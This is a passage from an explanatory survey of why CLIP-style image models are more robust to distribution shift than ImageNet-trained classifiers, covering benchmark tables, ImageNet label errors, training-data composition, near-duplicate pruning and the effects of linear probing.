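Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model was ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained for a final pass on larger images of 336 by 336 pixels. They compared it with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet because both have an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%.

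| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models have equal accuracy on ImageNet, the differences in the last column can be interpreted without a baseline line. The ResNet-101 is also typical of its kind. It scored 64.3% on ImageNetV2, and the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 64.4% for a network with 76.2% on ImageNet.

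The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative, because that test set kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-50 is closely related to the ResNet-101. But CLIP's different architecture alone doesn't explain its score, since the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 that Taesiri and colleagues tested reached only 9.6%.

The most quoted result is that CLIP shrank the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The gap is ImageNet accuracy, measured on matching classes, minus average accuracy on seven shifted sets (the five variants and two collections of video frames). The reduction varies between sets. For the two variants that cover all 1,000 classes, the table gives the gap directly. It fell by about half on ImageNetV2, from 11.9 points to 6.1, and by about two thirds on ImageNet-Sketch, from 51.0 to 16.0.

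OpenAI conjectured that ordinary networks "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who has studied only past exams, and that CLIP can't because it never trained on the benchmark. Later experiments compared this explanation with a simpler one, that CLIP scores higher on shifted test sets because its training images are varied.

### Using each test set's own class names

An ImageNet network can only predict ImageNet classes, which is a problem when a test set uses others. YouTube-BB, one of the two video collections, has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. Taori and colleagues had to count "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person", so even a network that could recognise an ordinary pedestrian had no correct class to predict.

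CLIP can classify images into new classes given only the class names. When Radford and colleagues replaced the ImageNet class names with each test set's own, accuracy rose by 26.9 points on YouTube-BB, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid and 2.3 on ObjectNet. It didn't change on the other four test sets, whose classes are all ImageNet classes. The average gain over the seven sets was about 5 points.

Most of this gain comes from removing a mismatch between two lists of labels, so it is weak evidence of how well CLIP handles unfamiliar pictures. Part of the drop in earlier networks' scores on the video sets also came from this mismatch, not from failures of recognition. On ObjectNet, removing the mismatch has far too small an effect to explain CLIP's 40-point lead.

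### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Companies soon trained similar models on far more data. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and compared it with its main competitors, which were trained on up to 15 billion images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, trained a model with 7 billion weights on images without captions or labels. They then used ImageNet's labelled images to fit a linear probe, a simple classifier on top of the frozen network.

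The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. A dash means that no score appears in the studies discussed here. ObjectNet scores are for the 113 classes shared with ImageNet.

| Model | Year | Test method | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | trained on ImageNet | 76.2 | 64.3 | 32.6 | 2.7 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| BiT, widest ResNet-152 | 2019 | fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87.5 | – | 58.7 | – | – | – |
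| Noisy Student | 2019 | trained on ImageNet and unlabelled images | 88.4 | – | – | 83.7 | – | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| BASIC (Google) | 2021 | zero-shot | 85.7 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 |
| CoCa (Google) | 2022 | zero-shot | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 |
| ViT-22B with a text encoder | 2023 | zero-shot | 85.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 96.0 | – |
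| SigLIP 2 (Google) | 2025 | zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | linear probe | 89.5 | 83.2 | 74.3 | 83.8 | 94.3 | – |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | linear probe | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| Perception Encoder | 2025 | linear probe | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
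| DINOv3 | 2025 | linear probe | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | free description | 72.5 | – | – | – | – | – |

Scores in different columns are not comparable, because choosing among the 200 classes of ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. Perception Encoder's 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 85.4% on ImageNet therefore don't show that cartoons are easier for it to classify than photographs.

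ObjectNet scores depend on the class list in the same way. Bolya and colleagues also tested their model on all 313 ObjectNet classes, and its accuracy fell to 79.0%, from 88.2% on 113 classes. SigLIP 2 fell from 88.0% to 78.1%. Some of the drop comes from the longer list and some from the different objects in the 200 added classes. Even so, 79.0% without any labelled ObjectNet pictures is far above the 31% that Barbu and colleagues got from a ResNet-152 after retraining its last layer on 64 pictures per class.

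Captions for zero-shot tests can also differ between test sets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) puts "This is a sketch of a" before the class names for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R. These captions give the classifier information about the kind of picture in the test set, which an ImageNet-trained network does not get before the test.

The rows are comparable only when the models were tested the same way. The same frozen ViT-22B image network scored 87.6% on ObjectNet with class weights computed from text, but 74.3% with a linear probe trained on ImageNet, even though the probe was 3.6 points better on ImageNet itself. Perception Encoder shows the same pattern, which is an example of the loss of robustness that often follows adaptation to ImageNet. The right comparison for DINOv3's 79.0% is therefore the 80.2% from Perception Encoder's own probe,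 not its 88.2%.

In that comparison, DINOv3, which was trained without captions, nearly matches Perception Encoder. It is behind by 0.2 points on ImageNetV2, about one point on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and two points on ImageNet-A. Its predecessor, DINOv2, was 13 points lower on ObjectNet and 10 lower on ImageNet-R. However, DINOv3's training data included the ImageNet training images, without their labels. Siméoni and colleagues note that the ViT-22B probe followed a slightly different procedure, so its row is only a rough reference.

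### What improved after CLIP

Since 2021, the best zero-shot score on ObjectNet has risen from 72.3% to 88.2%, still below the roughly 95% that people reached in the small test by Barbu and colleagues. On ImageNet-A, it has risen from 77.1% to 92.6%, above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people.

On ImageNetV2, by contrast, the five later models are 10 to 11 points more accurate than CLIP, which is almost exactly what their higher ImageNet accuracy would predict. The line from Recht and colleagues, $1.11\cdot\mathrm{acc}-20.2$, where acc is ImageNet accuracy, predicts 64.4% for CLIP and 74.6% for Perception Encoder, and the two models scored 5.7 and 5.6 points higher. All six zero-shot models in the table are between 5.1 and 5.8 points above the line, which is extrapolated slightly here because the best network used to fit it had an accuracy of 82.9%. Perception Encoder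 still loses 5.2 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the five people tested by Shankar and colleagues lost less than one.

The later gains came partly from better training recipes, not only from more data. Bolya and colleagues kept the dataset (2.3 billion pairs) and the amount of computation fixed while changing the recipe one step at a time. Five of the changes, including larger batches, a different optimiser and larger images at the end of training, together added 2.1 points on ImageNet but 5.0 points on the average of ImageNet and the five variants. Cropping the training images more heavily and varying their brightness and colour then added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. Fine-tuning the largest model on 22 million captioned videos raised scores by about one point on ObjectNet and 1.4 points on ImageNet-A.

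From this they concluded that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while robustness can also improve with better training. The experiment supports only the claim about robustness, because the dataset never changed in these steps. It shows that two models trained on the same images can differ in robustness by several points.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

All these scores count an answer as wrong when it differs from the label, and many ImageNet labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through related classes together, wrote a definition of each class after looking at its pictures, and drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight.

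They found that 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class and that 3.8% show none. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, counting 2,763 images with a single correct label that differs from the original, 1,387 with several correct labels that do not include the original, and 1,886 with no valid class. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is an American sidewinder, which looks almost the same. The error was discovered when a search traced the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

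Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%. Much of the difference between their count and the new annotators' count probably comes from how each group judged labels. The original workers confirmed a proposed label, while the new annotators started from the picture and sometimes redefined the class. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers, so any definition makes some of its labels wrong. Earlier relabelling projects found that between 11% and 21.6% of images had several correct labels, which also suggests that the results depend on the labelling rules. The new annotators were not wildlife experts, and a second round of checks is still under way.

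The annotators' new labels include the original label for 43,964 (91.4%) of the 48,114 images that have a valid class. A classifier that always named an object the annotators accept could therefore score at most about 91.4% on the original labels, and it would score lower if it sometimes named a different accepted object. EVA-02, a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, scored 91.3% on the original labels but got 8.6% of the images wrong on the new ones. It must have reached that score partly by repeating labels that the annotators rejected.

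An earlier study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), lets us estimate how often this happens. The group relabelled 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals, and rejected the original label in 2,972 images that had at least one valid class. They report how many images each model got right under the old labels, the new ones, and both. From these counts, we estimate that EVA-02 gave the rejected label for about 61% of the 2,972 images and an accepted one for about 28%. For GPT-4o, a chatbot that accepts images, both shares were about 38%.

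A likely reason is that ImageNet's training images came from the same searches and workers as its validation images, so a network trained on them also learned their systematic mistakes. This gives these networks an advantage on ImageNet that is unrelated to recognising objects. Some of the matches could also come from the network mistaking one object for another, since wrong labels often name lookalikes.

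### Chatbots as classifiers

Correcting the labels changes the scores of some kinds of models much more than others. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on the 48,114 images with a valid class, counting an answer as correct if it matched any accepted label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% |
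| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3, labelled by its nearest ImageNet training images | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| Noisy Student | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The three chatbots gained 5 to 6 points, while EVA-02 gained almost nothing. EVA-02's lead over SigLIP 2 shrank from 4.6 points to 2.4, so nearly half of that lead came from the labels.

However, the new labels may favour models trained on language. The annotators saw the 20 classes that an open version of CLIP rated most likely, and later saw chatbots' answers. In the study of 625 classes, annotators re-examined the disputed images with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous suggestions, and in about half of the cases they accepted it or added it to the label. GPT-4o's accuracy on the disputed images with one label then rose from 34% to 55%. Part of that rise is circular because GPT-4o's answers had helped to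 set the labels, but the annotators rejected its answers often enough that they were clearly not just copying them.

Chatbot scores also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. On one set of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when it chose between the correct class and three random ones, 90.7% when the three wrong classes were ones that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the correct one, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names. LLaVA-OneVision, an open chatbot, gave an answer that was not on the list in 27% of cases. It scored 43.4% when those answers counted as errors, and 62.0% when it described the picture freely and its description was matched to the class name closest in meaning.

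GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% in the large table by describing images freely, with all 1,000 classes included. GPT-4o's best score on the original labels was 76.4%, but its prompt contained the full list of classes and the test left out most of the wild animals. Because the conditions differed, the scores can't show which model recognises objects better. GPT-5.4's score also can't show that chatbots recognise objects worse than a 2019 classifier, because the classifier chose from the 1,000 possible answers and GPT-5.4 wasn't given the list.

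The new annotations also mark objects that are toys, drawings or other imitations. The organisers had asked for photographs only, but 410 validation images with a single label show such imitations. Accuracy on these images was lower than on all single-label images, by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2 (a convolutional network trained on labelled images), 7.3 for DINOv3, 4.2 for EVA-02 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. Each figure is uncertain by about two points because there are so few images, but the order agrees with the results on ImageNet-R, where models trained on captions did best.

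### Label errors in the variants

The variants also have label errors. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that answer was wrong for 4.7% of the images, judged by the new labels. On ImageNetV2, it disagreed with the label for 11.2% of 6,801 images. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, label errors account for the extra 6.4%, or 436 images. The table compares these estimates, as a share of each whole set, with Perception Encoder's zero-shot errors.

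| Test set | Perception Encoder's error rate | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 11.8% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.5% | 5.6% |

Volkov and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because they exclude every image on which the two models disagree. The estimates could still be too high, since the variants are harder than ImageNet and two models may agree on the same wrong answer more often on hard images. This concern is greatest for ImageNet-A, whose images Hendrycks and colleagues chose because a network misclassified them. But that filter would also have let mislabelled images through, because a network that classifies such an image correctly will not match its wrong label.

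If the estimate for ImageNet-A is even roughly right, most of Perception Encoder's remaining errors there may be labeling errors, and a lead of a point or two no longer means much. Wrong labels account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the errors on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch. Some of the other errors will be on pictures with several valid answers, but scores on ObjectNet's staged photographs and ImageNet-Sketch's black-and-white sketches can still reflect real differences between models.

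## Why pretraining on web images made classifiers more robust

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet classifiers in many ways, so its scores alone are not enough to tell which difference made it more robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of images and their proportions), the captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of the gain. They left out network design because Radford and colleagues had already found that the architecture and size of CLIP models did not affect their robustness.

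### Captions against labels on the same images

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and text written by ordinary people. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and a 2011 release of the collection listed each picture's web address. The researchers used these addresses to retrieve the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags, then removed profanity and any picture outside ImageNet's training set. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has text for 463,622 images, about a third of the training set. The text includes the name of the image's class in 94% of cases, but it reads like ordinary web text. For example, a picture of a payphone has the title "A Phone Call at Night".

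They trained the same ResNet-50 design on these images, once with CLIP's loss on the captions and once as an ordinary classifier on the labels. The classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet and the caption model 31.5%, so the two cannot be compared directly. But they had also trained classifiers on random subsets of the data, and two of these came close to the caption model's accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
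|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

The caption model does about two points better on ObjectNet than expected from its ImageNet accuracy, and about one point worse on the other three sets. CLIP beat a ResNet-101 on ObjectNet by almost 40 points.

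Captions might only have an effect with far more than 463,622 examples. Fang and colleagues therefore took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, and trained a new image encoder to match it on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

A more serious limitation is that all these models are poor classifiers, and a trend among poor classifiers may not hold among good ones. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using only 100 ImageNet classes, on which small training sets are enough for high accuracy. Its image collection, JANuS, gives every image both a caption and a label. Caption training showed no robustness advantage at any size up to 2.4 million images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images was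 about as accurate on the shifted sets as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which had trained on 400 million images. CLIP had not specialised in those 100 classes, so the match does not mean that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million in general.

Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 existing models. Among those trained on fewer than 400 million images, models trained on captions had no reliable robustness advantage on the full 1,000 classes, but they did on the list of 100. Above 400 million, the caption models looked somewhat more robust, but nobody had released a vision transformer trained on labels at that scale, so the comparison could not separate the effect of captions from that of architecture.

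### Web images without their captions

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they kept the web images and discarded nearly all the language. They used the captioned Flickr photographs of YFCC-15M, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train a vision transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and teaches the network to match them.
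2. Search the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, label an image if exactly one class appears, and discard the rest. This left 1.7 million images, or 11.4% of the set.
3. Fine-tune the network on those labels as an ordinary classifier.

Training used the captions only to look up class names and involved no language model. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same image encoder, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. In both cases, accuracy on the shifted sets was about 53% of ImageNet accuracy.

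This result also counts against the contrastive loss as a cause. SimCLR's loss is contrastive too, and it produced robust classifiers when trained on Flickr photographs. But when Fang and colleagues tested a later version of SimCLR and two related methods, all trained on ImageNet images, they found little or no effective robustness. The masked autoencoder, another method that trains without captions, hides most of a picture and learns to fill it in. Trained on ImageNet, it had more effective robustness than the contrastive methods but much less than CLIP, and Fang and colleagues could not explain why.

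The later scores of DINOv3, which nearly matched a caption-trained model, fit this account.

### Prompts at test time

CLIP's robustness might also have come from the texts that represent the classes. Fang and colleagues tested one trained CLIP model in more than a hundred ways. They varied the number of phrasings from 1 to 80, used up to four synonyms per class, took class names from different lists, and in some runs surrounded the names with random words.

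The wording of the prompts changed accuracy considerably. A few wordings raised effective robustness, but only because they lowered ImageNet accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect, so Fang and colleagues ruled out prompts as a cause of the robustness.

### More images or different images

The remaining possible explanations are the training set's size and its distribution. To rule out size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

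A simplified model shows why this can happen. Suppose a training set of $n$ images contains a share $\pi$ of drawings and otherwise photographs. Suppose also that a network's error on each kind of picture falls as a power of the number of training images of that kind:

$$e_{\text{photo}} = a\,[(1-\pi)n]^{-k}, \qquad e_{\text{drawing}} = b\,[\pi n]^{-k}.$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{e_{\text{drawing}}}{e_{\text{photo}}} = \frac{b}{a}\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)^{k}.$$

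The training set size $n$ cancels from the ratio of the two errors, so doubling $n$ lowers both errors by the same factor and moves the network along the trend line. The network's height above or below the line depends on $\pi$. With $k=0.3$ (an invented value), cutting the share of drawings from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the error on drawings relative to the error on photographs. This model does not include anything a network learns about drawings from photographs.

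Feuer and colleagues disagreed in part and listed dataset size among the important causes. In their experiments, a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 42% with about 120,000 images to 70% with 2.4 million. But each increase in size also added images from another source, such as LAION or YFCC, so size and distribution changed together.

Their results include a comparison that comes closer to separating the two:

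| Training images for a ResNet-50 | Number | Ordinary test | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet benchmark | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| JANuS, from several sources | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| Full ImageNet collection and benchmark | about 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

Training on ten times as many ImageNet pictures added about three points on the shifted sets, while changing the sources and keeping the dataset the same size added 15. The JANuS network had an advantage, because all its pictures showed the 100 tested classes and only about a tenth of ImageNet's did. But that would normally raise accuracy on the ordinary test too, where the JANuS network was almost five points worse.

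### Mixing sources

If the distribution matters, models trained on different web sources should differ in robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources, namely Flickr (the YFCC set), LAION and Conceptual Captions (both taken from web pages), Reddit, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, and Wikipedia. Each set had between 5 and 15 million images.

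No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock pictures did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and models trained on Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, all six sources followed the same line. Wikipedia's pictures, though carefully curated, were no better than sources with minimal filtering. Reddit may have done well on ObjectNet because people there mostly post snapshots of their own things, which would resemble ObjectNet's household photographs, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

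They then mixed sources. A model trained on 7.5 million YFCC and 7.5 million LAION images had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from just one of the sources. Using all 30 million images raised accuracy but left the model on almost the same line. When they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. The formula above gives the same pattern, because mixing two sets with different shares of drawings produces a set with a share in between.

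Adding a weaker source can therefore dilute the robustness that a better one provides, even as it raises accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave results on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture. A team could use this to estimate the effect of adding a new source without retraining on all the data.

### Copies of test images in the training data

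A simpler explanation for why web data helps is that the web contains the test images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both came from web searches, and CLIP's training images also came from the web. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) argued in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* that this overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness. In their measurements, a CLIP ViT-B/16 beat a ViT-B/16 with ordinary labelled training by 27 points on ImageNet-R and 10 on ImageNet-Sketch, but by only 2 on ObjectNet, and it was slightly worse on ImageNet-A. CLIP was also 17 points less accurate on ImageNet, so it still had high effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs.

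Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION, and up to 69% of those that had a near copy there.

The researchers then removed the advantage. They measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by how closely a CLIP model's lists of numbers for them agree. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture $x$ that was closer still:

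$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x) > \max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z).$$

The researchers started from a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training images with simple captions. After pruning, LAION is no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. They then trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on each pruned set.

| Training set | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
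|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Pruning near copies of the test images from LAION lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by about five points, to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network that scores 68.3% on ImageNet would be expected to get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruning removed little for ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, because LAION was no closer to their photographs than ImageNet was. Near copies therefore explain a small part of CLIP's lead on sketches and practically none of its lead on ObjectNet.

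Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a limitation of their own test. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the pruning removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, chairs and other objects, so the model had still seen many sketches.

### Training on photographs only

The same group closed this gap a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) set out to remove the whole style instead of individual pictures. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that kept fine surface texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. The group trained classifiers on these labels and kept only the images the classifiers were very confident about, which left 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions.

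Based on the classifiers' results, at least 7.9% of the de-duplicated LAION images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the set that the 2023 study had pruned against all six tests.

They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 57 million images of each of three kinds. The photograph scores are averages over ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. The rendition scores are averages over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five other DomainNet styles, including paintings, clip art and quick scribbles. For the last two columns, the researchers removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets, since ImageNet-R, for example, contains some ordinary photographs.

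| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Training without renditions reduced accuracy on renditions by about half but hardly changed accuracy on photographs. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on the same number of random LAION images. This ratio stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not close the gap.

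The strict filter also removed ambiguous pictures, such as statues and tattoos, which could help a model connect photographs with drawings. Their removal does not explain the lower score, because adding clear renditions without any ambiguous pictures was enough to restore it in full (second row of the table).

The models learned something about renditions from photographs. Their average accuracy of 22% on tests with up to 1,000 classes is far above chance, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

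The remaining renditions reconcile the two studies. To recognise a test picture, CLIP needs training on many pictures in a similar style, but not on a near copy. Its high scores on drawings show that it can recognise new examples of a familiar style, which ImageNet networks could not learn from their training data. The scores are weak evidence of how well it recognises styles missing from its training data. On such styles, the photograph-only models did about as badly as networks trained on ImageNet.

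Neither study tested whether CLIP can combine what it has learned from different images, for instance by recognising a sketch of a dog after training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Testing this would require removing every sketch of some classes from the training data and keeping the sketches of others. The 2024 study also tested only one kind of shift with one small architecture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger datasets because the ratio was so stable, but nobody has trained a photograph-only model on billions of images.

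The models trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as models trained on random LAION images, and more than networks trained on ImageNet. Drawings in the training data therefore do not explain CLIP's lead on ObjectNet. The most likely reason is that web photographs are more varied, but these experiments don't show which kind of variety matters. CLIP's lead also shrinks under the double baseline of Shi and colleagues.

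### Claims for architecture

Some researchers still attribute part of the robustness to network design. Feuer and colleagues compared VGG-16 with VOLO, a 2021 design based on the vision transformer, after training both only on ImageNet. Over four shifted test sets and three lists of classes, VOLO's accuracy averaged about 68% and VGG-16's about 37%. But VOLO is also much more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and these figures don't adjust for that.

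Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, built a CLIP model from Mamba networks, which read image patches in sequence and update a running memory instead of comparing every patch with every other. They trained it and transformer versions on the same 12 million captioned images. They reported that one of their two Mamba models had the highest average accuracy over five ImageNet variants, 35.2% against 33.2% for the best transformer, and argued that architecture can matter more than the amount of training data.

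| Test set | Mamba | Best transformer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 40.7% | 2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 37.0% | 34.4% | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6% | 47.8% | −1.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6% | 16.3% | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0% | 27.4% | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8% | 40.1% | 9.7 |

The Mamba model's gain on ImageNetV2 is about what its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts, and the model is slightly worse on the three sets where CLIP gained most over ImageNet networks. Without ImageNet-O, the two models have the same average. Hendrycks and colleagues designed ImageNet-O to test whether a network can detect objects that belong to none of its classes, so it measures something different from the other variants. These results show that Mamba makes a somewhat more accurate model when trained on 12 million images, but they don't show higher effective robustness on drawings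 or unusual photographs.

### What robust models have learned

Knowing that the training images matter does not explain what a network learns from them. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for differences inside 39 models, including 16 robust CLIP image encoders and networks of the same designs with other training. They examined the list of numbers $h_1,\dots,h_d$ that each encoder produces for a picture and calculated its kurtosis, which measures how extreme the largest values are:

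$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the list. Values that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. Many of the robust CLIP models had a far higher one, because a few of the numbers were enormous compared with the rest. Networks trained on ImageNet labels stayed near 3, and so did the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions. These outlier features could therefore serve as a sign of robustness that needs no shifted test set.

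Crabbé and colleagues suggested that large, varied training sets produce both the outlier features and the robustness. The outlier features may not contribute to the robustness. When the researchers fine-tuned the CLIP models on ImageNet, the outlier features disappeared, but part of the robustness remained.

CLIP models recognised more of 1,197 visual concepts, such as "flower", "street" or "pink", than networks trained on labels. But two of the three fragile models trained on ImageNet-Captions also recognised many, so recognising many concepts seems to result from training with text and not to make a model robust. The direction that mattered most in OpenAI's two vision transformers responded most clearly to meshed, flecked and perforated surfaces. Texture was still an important cue even in models with a much higher shape bias than a ResNet-50.

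## What fine-tuning does to robustness

CLIP scored high on shifted test sets without training on ImageNet's labels, and the variety of its training images explains most of its advantage. People who need more accuracy on a particular task usually adapt such a model with labelled examples, either by fitting a linear probe to its frozen outputs or by fine-tuning all of its weights. Both methods raise accuracy on the task but can lower it on other kinds of pictures.

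### A linear probe on CLIP

Radford and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the outputs of their best CLIP model, ViT-L/14, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, matching the best Instagram-trained network of 2018, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. The probe was worse than the zero-shot classifier on four of them, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Scores on the two video collections hardly changed, and only ImageNetV2 improved clearly, from 70.1% to 75.9%.

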